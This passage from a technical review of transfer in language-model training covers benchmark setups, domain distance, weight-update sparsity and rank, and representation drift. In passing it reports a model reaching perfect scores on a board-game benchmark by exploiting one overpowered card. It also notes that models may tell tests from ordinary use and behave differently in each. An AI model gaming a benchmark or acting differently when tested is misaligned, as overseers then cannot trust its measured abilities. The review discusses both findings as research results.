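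Another model shows the same effect. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when its hidden reasoning was preserved and long histories were condensed. Neither setting gives the model any information about the games, so the higher scores reflect real ability to play them. But someone comparing an old model in the standard setup with a new one in the adapted setup could mistake better memory management for transfer from training. ARC Prize had also changed the standard setup slightly by the time of the Opus 4.8 result, rewording the prompt to invite models to carry information forward, so scores from March and November may not be strictly comparable.

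A change of setup can't explain most of the rise from 1.5% to 70.3%, but targeted training might. Anyone can play the public games, and a developer could build thousands of similar ones for practice. The semi-private games would then be new examples of a familiar genre. OpenAI was studying its results on the benchmark closely by July. However, in the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels. This is strong evidence that the model can learn the rules of a new game of this kind, but it doesn't show whether the ability came from practice on similar games or from training in other domains.

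New games can also contain shortcuts that their designers missed. Epoch AI reports that GPT-6 Astra got perfect scores in more than half of its attempts at another benchmark, a long strategic board game, by exploiting one overpowered card. Epoch AI has since banned the card. The model played well under the original rules, but it needed a narrower range of strategic skills than a perfect score would suggest.

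### A humanoid robot controlled by language models

In November 2026 Artificial Analysis had nine language models control a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. According to Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, the models write code to direct the robot in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model gets five practice runs per task and can save instructions for itself. Artificial Analysis then tests it in scenes with different room layouts and lighting.

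GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 61 successes in 100 episodes. It excelled at playing a toy piano, using an abacus and working at a conveyor. All nine models got full scores for walking around a warehouse, but none got any laundry into the washing machine. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models placed five dishes in total.

The setup brings controlling a body closer to predicting text than it seems, because the models did their part by writing code, which they had practised extensively, while a separate controller kept the robot balanced. In Anthropic's own tests, language models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints themselves, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller that had already been trained. In another experiment, with physical robot arms, better control software raised the same model's successes at standing up bottles from 5 out of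 10 to 10 out of 10. The model was GPT-6.2 Astra.

The choice of tasks also matters. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* examined GPT-6 Astra's brief lead on RoboDojo, a different suite of 42 simulated tasks. The model did very well on tasks that required general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest number, but struggled with precise movements. It might not have ranked first if the suite had included a few more precision tasks.

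The main rival explanation for the humanoid test results is that the setup helped the models. Developers couldn't have prepared for this benchmark before its first results, because nobody had published it. They may have trained their models on other robot tasks, but outsiders can't check.

### Distance between domains

A test suite whose domains range from near to far needs some measure of distance, and subject matter is an unreliable one. *When Domains Interact* (2026) trained models on mathematics, science, logic and puzzles. Logic training raised accuracy on the logic test to about 97%, while accuracy mostly levelled off at around 30% with training in the other three domains. Most people would probably consider logic and puzzles similar. Puzzle training did help with logic more than mathematics or science training did, but only puzzle training noticeably improved the puzzle test. The study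 suggests that pre-training may have contained too little logic and too few puzzles.

What an agent has to do may matter more for transfer than the subject of the task. Among the six social environments in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, transfer was clearest between those with similar patterns of interaction. The distance between domains also depends on the model. In experiments by Cheng, Huang and colleagues, mathematics training had opposite effects on Qwen and Gemma models, both in tool use and on many other tests, so no fixed list of distances can be right for both.

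A hard task can easily be mistaken for one that is far from the training data. Loading a dishwasher might be hard for a language model because it resembles nothing in the training data, or because simulated fingers are hard to control. Epoch AI argues that a good test of far transfer needs tasks that are clearly far from the training data and not hard for AI for any other reason.

#### Identical questions with different labels

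*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case in which two domains contain the same questions, but training in either one ruins performance in the other. The questions came from ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice science test unrelated to ARC-AGI. The domains differed only in the label before each question, "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B".

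The researchers first used supervised fine-tuning to teach a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model to answer as one of two characters. Alice answers questions labelled A correctly and refuses those labelled B, and Bob does the reverse. Each character begins by giving its name. The training set had 1,500 examples, made up of both characters' responses to 375 questions under both labels. Afterwards, the model answered as each character about half the time, and its accuracy was 40% under either label.

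They then applied reinforcement learning to questions labelled A, rewarding correct answers. The model began to answer as Alice every time. Its accuracy on A rose to 63%, close to the 65% it had before any of this training, and its accuracy on B fell to zero. When they trained it on B instead, the model began to answer as Bob and its performance on A collapsed.

A simple model explains the result. Let *w*ᵢ be the probability that the model answers as character *i*, and let *S*ₜ⁽ⁱ⁾ be that character's score in domain *t*. If training changes only these probabilities, then

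$$S_t = \sum_i w_i\,S_t^{(i)}, \qquad T_{s\to t} = \sum_i \Delta w_i\,S_t^{(i)}$$

Suppose each character answers 60% of questions correctly under its own label and refuses them all under the other. With both at a probability of 0.5, the model scores 30% on each label. When Alice's probability rises to 1, the model scores 60% on her label and 0% on the other. In preliminary runs that sampled answers at random, accuracy on A did rise from about 30% to 60%. The main runs always took the model's most likely words. This exaggerated small imbalances between the characters, which probably explains the higher starting score.

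On this account, two domains are close for a model if the ways of responding that earn rewards in one also work in the other. The content of the questions matters only as far as it affects which way of responding the model uses.

The effect persisted with more than two characters and without artificial labels. With six labels and twenty characters, each answering under three of the labels, training on A, D and F brought accuracy to about 60% on those labels and to zero on the other three. When the two domains were ARC-Easy and a reading test for schoolchildren, performance in the untrained one again fell to zero. The effect also appeared in a 27-billion-parameter model.

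Barzdukas and colleagues created the split deliberately, and they don't expect natural failures to be so clear-cut. Their experiment proves only that identical content doesn't guarantee transfer. Milder natural splits are plausible, because models can often distinguish a test from ordinary use and might behave differently in each. Transfer experiments should therefore include at least one pair of domains with the same questions presented in different ways. A large gap within that pair would mean that the model is responding to the presentation, and that a loss in other domains might have nothing to do with their subject matter.

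### Specification for a held-out suite

A suite for testing transfer should cover several distances, with at least three domains at each, so that one odd domain can't determine the result. For a model that will train on competition mathematics, the domains might look like this:

| Distance | What is new | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Wrapping only | The same mathematics problems in a different answer format |
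| Near | Questions | Competition problems written after the data was collected |
| Middle | Task type | Finding the error in a written proof |
| Far | Subject | Scheduling deliveries, with a number as the answer |
| Farthest | Subject and task type | Playing an unfamiliar game, or rebuilding a program |

These distances are predictions, so if training raises scores in a "far" domain more than in a "near" one, the researchers should report that and look for the skill the far domain shares with the training domain. They should not move the domain to a different row afterwards.

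Before training starts, the researchers should register the domains, their predicted distances, the prompts, the tools and token limits, the scoring rules, and how they will choose the checkpoint. They can also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the questions, a short code that would change if anyone altered the files. This lets them prove later that the questions stayed the same without revealing them now. If the setup could matter as much as it did in ARC-AGI-3, they should register two setups and test the models from before and after training in both. They should also search the training data for each domain's questions and task types, and include that search in the record.

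People should attempt the same tasks as the model, with the same information, mainly to show that the tasks are solvable. For ARC-AGI-2, between 2 and 10 people from the general public tried each task, and ARC Prize kept only tasks that at least two of them solved. Where skill varies widely, the human baseline should include people of different skill levels. In Epoch AI's chess test, five players with ratings from 1700 to 2400 got between 40% and 75% right, and the highest-rated player only tied for first. People and models should also have the same tools. ARC Prize warns against comparing its human results with those of a model that could write and run code, because its human players couldn't.

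**Floor and ceiling.** The base model's starting score determines how large a gain the test can show. On the S-shaped curve of the Rosetta Stone formula, tripling the odds of a correct answer adds at least 12 points to any score between 20% and 80%, but only 1 or 2 points to a score of 98% or 1%. On a 200-question test, a 2-point gain is four questions, which could easily be chance. The base model should therefore score between roughly 20% and 80% in every domain, after correcting for guessing. A transfer test using ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 might have missed a real improvement because models scored so close to zero. In the adapted setup, it now has no room left to show a gain.

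Researchers should also check whether a low starting score comes from the model's failure to follow the format. They can ask the questions again with a few worked examples, or accept correct answers in any readable form. If the score jumps, the original prompt was measuring how well the model followed the format.

Testing for an analogue of the sharp left turn also requires tasks that the base model can't yet do. Researchers can include these and still avoid floor effects by using several levels of difficulty within each domain. They can measure modest gains at the middle levels and use the hardest level, where the base model fails even with many tries, to detect an ability the model previously lacked. Program-generated tasks suit this best, because researchers can make harder versions without changing the subject or the answer format.

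## What changes in the model's parameters

Test scores can show that several domains improved, but not whether they improved for the same reason. When a developer publishes a model's weights from before and after training, researchers can also examine what the training changed. A larger change in the weights does not necessarily mean a more general gain.

In Huan and colleagues' controlled study, changing more of the model's weights did not produce broader gains. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) later compared the trained models' weights with the base model's in *The Path Not Taken*. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with long worked solutions had changed about 81% of the weights and reinforcement learning about 32%, but only reinforcement learning had raised every benchmark score.

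### Sparsity, rank and singular values

A language model keeps most of its weights in a few hundred matrices, each of which turns one list of numbers into another as text passes through the network. The update to a matrix is the difference between its values after and before training:

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{after}} - W_{\text{before}}$$

Real updates have millions of entries, but two tiny ones are enough to show the properties that researchers measure:

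$$A=\begin{pmatrix}2&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Sparsity is the share of entries that are zero, which are the weights that training didn't change. It is 67% for *A* and 0% for *B*. Rank is the number of linearly independent rows. Every row of *B* is a copy of the first, so its rank is 1. No row of *A* is a linear combination of the others, so *A* has the maximum rank of 3. An update that leaves most weights unchanged can therefore have a higher rank than one that changes every weight.

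Singular value decomposition splits an update into separate directions:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each term adds a pattern *u* to the matrix's output when the input contains a pattern *v*, and the singular value *σ* is the strength of that response. *A* has singular values of 2, 1 and 1, while *B* has one nonzero singular value, 3. The squares of a matrix's singular values add up to the sum of its squared entries, a common measure of an update's size. For *A* this total is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, and the leading direction accounts for two thirds of it. *A* still has full rank because rank counts every direction with a nonzero singular value equally.

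### Where reinforcement learning changes the weights

In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning, across seven algorithms and ten models. They defined reinforcement learning broadly, including methods such as DPO, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. It changed roughly 5 to 30% of the weights, while supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changed 85 to 94%. The changes from reinforcement learning were spread over nearly all the weight matrices, and in the four models for which they reported rank, the updates' rank averaged over 99% of the maximum possible.

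DPO changed only 4.8% of the weights in the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model, but that is still more than three billion weights.

The sparsity of the update seems to depend more on the training data than on the type of training. SFT on a model's own correct answers left 91.2% of its weights unchanged, while DPO on answers unlike those the model would write left only about 7% unchanged. A sparse update therefore suggests that the model was trained on text it was already likely to produce, and such training could improve one skill or many.

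The location of the changes isn't a reliable guide either. Zhu and colleagues compared five models trained from the same 1.5-billion-parameter starting point, some on mathematics, some on code and some on a mixture. In one typical layer, about 58% of the weights that changed in at least one of two runs changed in both, compared with about 43% expected by chance. This could suggest that mathematics and code training improve something in common.

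A further experiment supports a different explanation, that the internal arrangement of the starting model strongly influences where changes occur. In another model, the researchers rotated or rearranged the weights of two layers without changing the model's output. The overlap between the original and altered models' updates fell to chance in those layers and stayed high in the others. Two unrelated skills could therefore alter many of the same weights.

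The direction in which weights change is more informative than which weights change. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) took the weights that changed in more than one domain's training and compared their directions of change. These were modestly similar across domains, and more similar among the three reasoning domains than between those domains and instruction following or agent tasks. A partly shared cause would produce this pattern, but so would learning the same answer format.

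Each original weight matrix also has its own singular directions, and the strongest have the largest effect on its output. In the models that Zhu and colleagues examined, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) barely changed these main directions or their singular values, while SFT rotated the directions much more. The researchers argue that RLVR keeps each training step close to the model's current behaviour, and that such steps tend to avoid the main directions in a well-trained network.

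In an experiment that restricted which weights could change, training only the half most closely tied to the main directions gave the slowest progress. Training the other half along with all the small weights, about 70% of the total, nearly matched ordinary training. Leaving the main directions alone may help a model keep its old abilities, but we can't infer from this how many new ones improve.

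### Number precision

Much of the measured sparsity comes from rounding. Models usually run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that stores only two or three significant digits. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) calculate that a change must exceed about 1/256 of a weight to alter its stored value. For a weight of 0.02, that is about 0.00008. A typical reinforcement learning step moves a weight by about 0.000003, so it would take about 26 steps in the same direction to change the stored value.

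In one set of experiments, about 99% of weights received a nonzero training signal at each step, but about 99% had the same bfloat16 value afterwards. Training software usually also keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights, where changes too small to alter the bfloat16 values can accumulate. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports that in one run with a 30-billion-parameter model, only 0.54% of the weights in the 32-bit copy stayed the same after an update.

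Zhu and colleagues agree that precision matters, since most of the sparsity disappeared when they raised the learning rate. But they don't think rounding is the underlying cause, because rounding hides small changes, and training must still make the changes consistently smaller in some places than in others. They also replaced Mukherjee and colleagues' fixed threshold for counting a weight as changed with one that depends on the size of the weight. With this measure, reinforcement learning still left more weights unchanged (36 to 92%) than SFT did (0.6 to 18.8%).

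The two accounts are largely compatible. When a model runs in bfloat16, the unchanged weights are identical to the old ones. But the percentage of unchanged weights depends on how large the updates were compared with a rounding threshold, which is not necessarily related to how many skills improved.

### Keeping one direction per matrix

Rank-1 extraction tests how much of an update the model needs. Researchers keep only the leading direction of each matrix's update, scale it up to the size of the whole update, and add it to the base model. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2025) found that the resulting models had on average about 99% of the fully trained models' accuracy on reasoning tests, mostly in mathematics. The method worked much worse on updates from SFT.

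The 99% figure compares accuracies, which makes it look more impressive than a comparison of gains would. *Selective Transfer of RL Updates for Visual Reasoning* (Ji, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports an example. Reinforcement learning raised a model's score on a mathematics test from 62.0 to 76.2, and the rank-1 version scored 75.8. The rank-1 version therefore had 99.5% of the trained model's accuracy and 97% of its gain. The base model already had 81% of the trained model's accuracy.

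This result is consistent with the finding that updates have nearly full rank. In the same model, the leading direction typically accounted for 18% of an update's squared size, with the rest spread over many weaker directions. A rank-1 model keeps only the leading direction of the update, typically multiplied by 2.36 to match the full update's size.

Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, examined what this does outside mathematics. They tested five trained models before and after rank-1 extraction on instruction following (IF-Eval), general knowledge (MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro) and safety (SafetyBench):

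| Model | IF-Eval | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-R1 | 78.2 → 74.6 | 74.3 → 71.2 | 52.9 → 49.6 | 77.4 → 73.2 |
| DeepMath-Zero-7B | 38.7 → 31.6 | 78.0 → 74.8 | 60.1 → 57.2 | 82.3 → 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-DAPO | 53.4 → 46.7 | 86.5 → 83.4 | 68.3 → 64.5 | 86.6 → 82.2 |
| Qwen3-8B-DAPO-Math | 52.0 → 55.0 | 76.6 → 73.9 | 62.4 → 58.9 | 54.9 → 51.1 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Thinking-R1 | 60.9 → 57.7 | 61.5 → 67.8 | 35.4 → 41.9 | 45.2 → 66.1 |

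Many of the individual losses are only slightly larger than the margins of error, which are mostly 1 to 2 points per score. But the four Qwen-based models scored lower in 15 of 16 comparisons, which is unlikely to be chance. Ye and colleagues conclude that the leading direction carries the gain in mathematical reasoning and that the weaker directions preserve the model's other abilities.

They don't give mathematics scores for these five models, so the evidence that the mathematics gain survives comes mainly from Cai and colleagues. In a separate experiment that also supports this, Ye and colleagues trained two models on number puzzles and word problems, cutting the accumulated update back to its leading directions every ten steps. Training rewards were lower than in ordinary runs, but test accuracy was only slightly lower.

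The Llama model is an exception on three of the four tests, with a gain of 21 points on SafetyBench. Its training combined reinforcement learning with two rounds of SFT, and the researchers suggest that rank-1 extraction removed some of the damage from SFT. To check this, they would need the scores of the original Llama model, which the comparison leaves out.

The model in the first row, Qwen2.5-7B-R1, was apparently trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Full training raised the MMLU-Pro score from 45.0 to 52.9, and the rank-1 version kept more than half of that gain. On the other three tests, full training changed the scores by less than a point, but the rank-1 version scored 3.5 to 5.1 points below the starting model. Losing the gains from training would only return the model to its starting scores, so either the weaker directions had been offsetting harm from the leading one, or scaling up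 the leading direction caused the harm. Testing the leading direction at its original strength would help separate these explanations.

### Small changes with wide effects

These results give little support to the idea that the size of an update shows how broad the gain is. Suppose a model works step by step on 10% of problems and answers the rest immediately. In each of ten domains, it is right 70% of the time when it works in steps and 30% when it doesn't. If training raises the share of step-by-step answers to 90%, the score in every domain rises from 34% to 66%. A small change to whichever parameters control this choice could be enough. Memorizing the answers to thousands of exam questions, however, might require changes throughout the network and help only with that exam.

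A rank of 1 doesn't imply a single cause, although Ye and colleagues describe the leading direction as a switch for reasoning. Ji and colleagues studied a model with updates to 252 matrices, so its rank-1 version still contained 252 separate directions. Each direction takes about 8,000 numbers to specify for a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, far fewer than the matrix's 17 million entries, but the directions across the whole network could still encode several skills.

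### Removing or transplanting part of an update

Researchers can learn more by changing the update and measuring what happens to the gains. Let *P* be part of the update from training in a source domain, such as its leading directions or the changes in the middle layers. The share of the gain in domain *t* that *P* produces alone is

$$k_t(P)=\frac{S_t(M_0+P)-S_t(M_0)}{S_t(M_s)-S_t(M_0)}$$

where *M*₀ is the base model, *M*ₛ is the trained model and *S*ₜ is the score. If one shared cause produced the gains in the source and target domains, *k* should rise and fall in both as researchers try different parts.

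Suppose training on mathematics raised a model's mathematics score by 20 points and its programming score by 10. If undoing the changes to the middle layers reduced those gains to 5 and 3 points, that would be consistent with a shared cause. If it reduced them to 4 and 9 points instead, most of the programming gain would have come from something other than those changes.

Removing part of a parameter update can also reduce the gains in both domains by damaging the model, even if the gains have separate causes. To check for this, the experiment needs a control that removes a random part of the same size and a test in a domain the training didn't affect. Two separate causes might also occupy the same part of the update, so researchers should divide it in several ways. A removal that eliminates one gain and spares the other is stronger evidence of separate causes than a removal that reduces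 both is of a shared cause.

Transplanting part of an update into another model avoids some of these problems, since random damage rarely raises scores. Zbeeb, Hammoud and Ghanem (2025), in *Reasoning Vectors*, took two Qwen2.5 models trained on grade-school word problems, one by SFT and one with reinforcement learning, and subtracted the weights of the first from those of the second. They then added the difference to a third model, which already followed instructions. Without any change to the prompt, the scores were:

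| Test | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (word problems) | 45.1 → 47.7 | 55.3 → 58.9 |
| HumanEval (code) | 54.9 → 57.1 | 76.8 → 79.3 |
| SciQ (science) | 25.6 → 27.1 | 39.6 → 38.1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 6.7 → 16.9 | 27.3 → 28.2 |

An update from mathematics training improved coding performance in both models, as expected if gains in the two domains share a cause. But each result comes from a single run, and the HumanEval gains amount to about four problems out of 164. The BIG-Bench Hard gain was large, but the starting score was so low that answer format may explain much of the improvement.

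Zbeeb and colleagues also subtracted the difference from the smaller model, and its GSM8K score fell to 33.4. They didn't report its programming score after the subtraction, so it's unclear whether the two abilities fell together. They also didn't subtract a random change of the same size, so general damage to the model could explain the fall.

Ji and colleagues trained a text model on mathematics with reinforcement learning, then moved the language weights of a related vision-language model 5% of the way towards it. This raised the vision-language model's score on MathVista, a test of mathematics with images, from 75.0 to 76.7. When they replaced the reinforcement-learning update with its leading directions at the same overall size, the score rose to 81.0. As controls, they also tried random directions, which gave an average of 74.1, and the update's weakest directions, which gave 73.1.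 Both were below the starting score.

The leading directions therefore carried both the text model's gain in mathematics and a gain in a different kind of task. They also raised the score on MMStar, a broader visual test, from 54.8 to 59.7, but barely changed scores on tests of reading text in images and of reporting objects that aren't there. In two other model families, the leading directions beat the full update in seven of ten comparisons. This is good evidence that the same part of an update can matter in both source and target. But most of the target tests involved mathematics, and a full test would also compare how much of the source gain remains with the random and weakest directions.

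Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, divided the layers of vision-language models into early, middle and late thirds, and combined thirds from before and after reinforcement learning. They scored each combination on vision, reasoning about text, and consistency, meaning the ability to reach the same correct answer from an image and from a written description of it. In one model family, taking the middle and late thirds from the RL-trained model raised text reasoning from 78 to 81 and consistency from 55 to 59, but lowered vision from 47 to 42. In another family, vision rose slightly along with the other two scores.

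Li and colleagues also repeated the training with one third of the layers frozen. Ordinary training had raised text reasoning from 26 to 34 and consistency from 21 to 29, while vision fell from 34 to 33. With the middle layers frozen, text reasoning reached 38 and consistency still reached 29, but vision fell to 25. Vision and reasoning therefore don't seem to depend on a single shared change. With the late layers frozen, the model kept all of its gain in text reasoning and six of the eight points in consistency. These scores give little support to their conclusion that changes in the late layers are necessary for the gains.

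## What changes in the model's representations

A change to a model's weights affects its output only on text that triggers the change. Even a large change along one direction of the update won't alter the model's answers to programming questions if those questions never produce *v*, the input pattern that direction responds to. A small change can affect almost every answer if almost every text produces *v*.

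Researchers also study activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes a particular text. After each layer, the model represents every token (a word or piece of a word) by a list of several thousand activations called a hidden state. The final layer's hidden states determine the probability of each possible next token. Because hidden states, unlike weights, depend on the text, researchers can measure separately how training changes them for mathematics problems, planning problems and requests for emails.

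### Hidden-state shift and output divergence

Huan and colleagues measured both hidden states and output probabilities in the three models from their controlled study. For the hidden states, they gave the base model and each trained model the same texts. At every layer, they used principal component analysis to find the two directions along which the hidden states varied most, and calculated each model's average position along them. The shift is

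$$d = \left\lVert \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\left(z_i^{\text{after}} - z_i^{\text{before}}\right)\right\rVert$$

where *z*ᵢ is the pair of average positions at layer *i* and *L* is the number of layers. The last column below gives the change in the average score on the four non-reasoning benchmarks, in points:

| Training | Shift, mathematics | Shift, other reasoning | Shift, non-reasoning | Non-reasoning score |
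|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, no thinking | 21.4 | 10.9 | 113.7 | −16.6 |
| SFT, thinking | 19.2 | 6.7 | 38.2 | −24.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 8.5 | 3.5 | 36.9 | +7.6 |

Reinforcement learning shifted the model's hidden states the least on all three kinds of task, and Huan and colleagues conclude that it transfers better because it keeps the model's internal structure stable. The results on non-reasoning tasks fit this explanation poorly. On those tasks, reinforcement learning and SFT with thinking shifted the hidden states by nearly the same amount, but reinforcement learning raised the scores while SFT with thinking lowered them. SFT without thinking shifted the hidden states three times as far but lowered the scores less than SFT with thinking did.

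The published models in the audit show a similar mismatch. S1.1-32B, an SFT model, had a shift of only 7.5 on non-reasoning tasks and got worse at them. Among the models trained with reinforcement learning, General-Reasoner-Qwen3-14B had a shift of 64.8 and improved, while DAPO-Qwen-32B had a shift of 1.1 and got worse.

The formula averages over layers before it measures the distance, so movements in opposite directions at different layers cancel out. It also keeps only the two directions that vary most, out of several thousand, and these aren't necessarily the ones that matter most for the answer.

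The second measure avoids these problems by comparing the models' probabilities for the next token. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two sets of probabilities is

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_w p(w)\,\log\frac{p(w)}{q(w)}$$

where *p*(*w*) and *q*(*w*) are the probabilities that the two models give to token *w*. It is zero when the models agree exactly. If *q* gives two tokens 50% each and *p* gives them 70% and 30%, the divergence is about 0.08. If *p* gives them 90% and 10%, it is about 0.37. On MATH500, Huan and colleagues measured almost exactly these values, 0.084 for reinforcement learning and 0.372 for SFT without thinking. On the instruction-following test IFEval, the divergences were 0.019 and 0.283.

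They also checked how the base model ranked, by probability, each token that a trained model wrote. The difference in rank averaged 0.98 places for reinforcement learning and 10.6 for SFT without thinking. In one word problem, 15 tokens changed rank in the reinforcement-learning model's answer and 390 in an SFT model's. Many of the 390 were words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which the SFT model also used when asked for an email. The counts partly reflect length, since SFT answers can be very long, but the example shows how mathematics training can change a model's writing on unrelated requests.

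### Whether small drift shows transfer

Small drift alone isn't evidence of transfer, since a model that gets no further training has neither, but it may indicate that training did little damage. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, with dozens of settings for both SFT and reinforcement learning. They tested it on six unrelated benchmarks, including general knowledge, instruction following and programming. The KL divergence from the original model, measured only on the new task, explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. Neither the size nor the sparsity of the weight changes consistently predicted forgetting.

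Shenfeld and colleagues ran a cleaner test on a small image-recognition network that first learned to recognize digits and clothing, then had to label digits as odd or even. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even digit, so many different sets of labels were accurate. When they used SFT with the accurate labels closest to the network's existing outputs, the network forgot less about clothing than it did after reinforcement learning. The distance between the training examples and the model's existing outputs therefore seems to affect forgetting more than the training method does.

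In Shenfeld and colleagues' language-model experiments, reinforcement learning raised scores on the new task while scores on unrelated benchmarks stayed nearly constant. Small drift came with no forgetting but also no noticeable gain elsewhere, so the absence of damage is not the same as transfer. In Huan and colleagues' study, small drift came with gains on all twelve benchmarks. One likely reason for the difference is that Shenfeld and colleagues started from a model that already followed instructions, which had less to gain from learning to answer in a usable form.

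The link between KL divergence and forgetting is uncertain. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and losses on other tasks, across all its models, methods and datasets. Divergence therefore accounts for about 27% of the variation in those losses, and some models with larger divergences forgot less than models with smaller ones.

### Constructive model diffing

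Drift measures how far a model has moved, but not what it now does differently. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) investigated this by adding a few interpretable parts to a base model and checking how much of the trained model's advantage this recovered.

They began by looking for common types of reasoning step. They had the trained models answer about 12,000 exam questions in many subjects, split the answers into sentences, and averaged the hidden states within each sentence. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes complicated activations as combinations of a few patterns, then learned to reconstruct these averages:

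$$s=\mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)\big),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,s+b'$$

Here *x* is the average hidden state of a sentence and *x̂* is its reconstruction. TopK keeps the three largest entries of *s* and sets the rest to zero, so each sentence is represented as a mixture of at most three patterns. The autoencoders in the main experiments had only 5 to 15 patterns, so each pattern had to cover a common type of sentence. Another language model named the types based on examples, using labels such as "Problem Decomposition" and "Answer Declaration".

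The next step was to make a steering vector for each type of reasoning step, which is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's hidden state to push it towards some behaviour. Venhoff and colleagues ran the trained model's answers through the base model and marked every token that the base model would not have chosen. The autoencoder identified the type of step at each of these points. They then adjusted each vector so that adding it at steps of its type made the base model more likely to choose the trained model's token. A small extra network set the strength of the steering.

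In the finished hybrid, the base model writes the answer, and a program compares each token the base model chooses with the trained model's choice. If the two agree, the hybrid keeps the token. If they disagree, the autoencoder uses the trained model's hidden state to pick a type of step, and the program adds the matching vector to the base model's hidden state. The base model still chooses the token after this steering.

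The recovery is the hybrid's gain over the base model divided by the trained model's gain. The results for MATH500 include four Open-Reasoner-Zero (ORZ) models, trained with reinforcement learning, and four R1-Distill models, which learned by SFT to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1:

| Trained model | Base score | Hybrid score | Trained score | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-0.5B | 27.3 | 36.2 | 36.6 | 95% |
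| ORZ-1.5B | 39.1 | 55.2 | 58.6 | 83% |
| ORZ-7B | 63.9 | 75.7 | 87.6 | 50% |
| ORZ-32B | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 60% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 66.5 | 68.1 | 93.4 | 6% |
| R1-Distill-8B | 32.3 | 33.1 | 94.0 | 1% |
| R1-Distill-14B | 63.4 | 69.5 | 97.0 | 18% |
| R1-Distill-32B | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 15% |

Averaged over three mathematics benchmarks, the hybrids recovered about 76% of the gap for reinforcement learning and 11% for SFT. The 11% figure seems to include QwQ-32B, which had both kinds of training. The four R1-Distill models alone average 8.5%. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already knows, while imitating a stronger model also teaches it new steps. Their conclusion is close to the view in the elicitation dispute that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens existing abilities.

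Tests with two of the ORZ models show that most parts of the method matter. The complete hybrid recovered about 77% of the gap. Choosing the type of step at random cut recovery to 20–28%, and using random vectors made the hybrid worse than the base model. Steering at random points in the text eliminated the gain for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, but the 32-billion-parameter model still recovered 28% of the gap, so timing doesn't explain the whole gain.

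The average of 76% also depends heavily on the small models. For the two larger ORZ models, the hybrids recovered only 49% to 60% of the gain on the two harder benchmarks. Prompts may account for some of the remaining gap, because only the trained models received an instruction to reason step by step. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the low recovery for SFT could mean that the method failed to find good vectors.

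Every benchmark tested mathematics, so none of these percentages measures transfer. Two of the step types the autoencoder found for ORZ-32B involve calculation, and together they accounted for 49% of the steering on MATH500. Much of what the hybrid recovered could therefore be specific to calculation. To test transfer, researchers could learn the vectors from mathematics answers alone and measure the recovery in programming or planning. They would first need step types that suit those domains, because the current ones lean towards mathematics. High recovery would suggest that the same decisions about when to use a reasoning step produce the gains in both domains.

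### Reused directions

A base model can contain a useful pattern without using it the way the trained model does. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin et al., 2025) studies backtracking, in which a model abandons one line of reasoning and tries another, often after writing "Wait". The paper compares Llama 3.1 8B with R1-Distill-8B, a version of it trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs.

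One study ran the trained model's answers through the base model and averaged the base model's hidden states about 8 to 13 tokens before each backtrack. Subtracting the average over all tokens from this average gave a direction associated with the tokens just before backtracking. Adding this direction to the trained model's hidden states made it backtrack more, but adding it to the base model's did not. The same calculation on the trained model's hidden states gave a similar direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.74 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated).

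The base model therefore already represented a direction that the trained model uses to start backtracking, and training seems to have added the connection from that direction to backtracking. This fits Venhoff and colleagues' result for the same pair of models, where steering the base model recovered almost nothing. A vector that activates an existing pattern can't easily supply a connection that the base model lacks. The evidence comes from one pair of models and covers only part of the mechanism. The direction is often present when the model doesn't backtrack, and sometimes absent when it does.

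### Latent policy states

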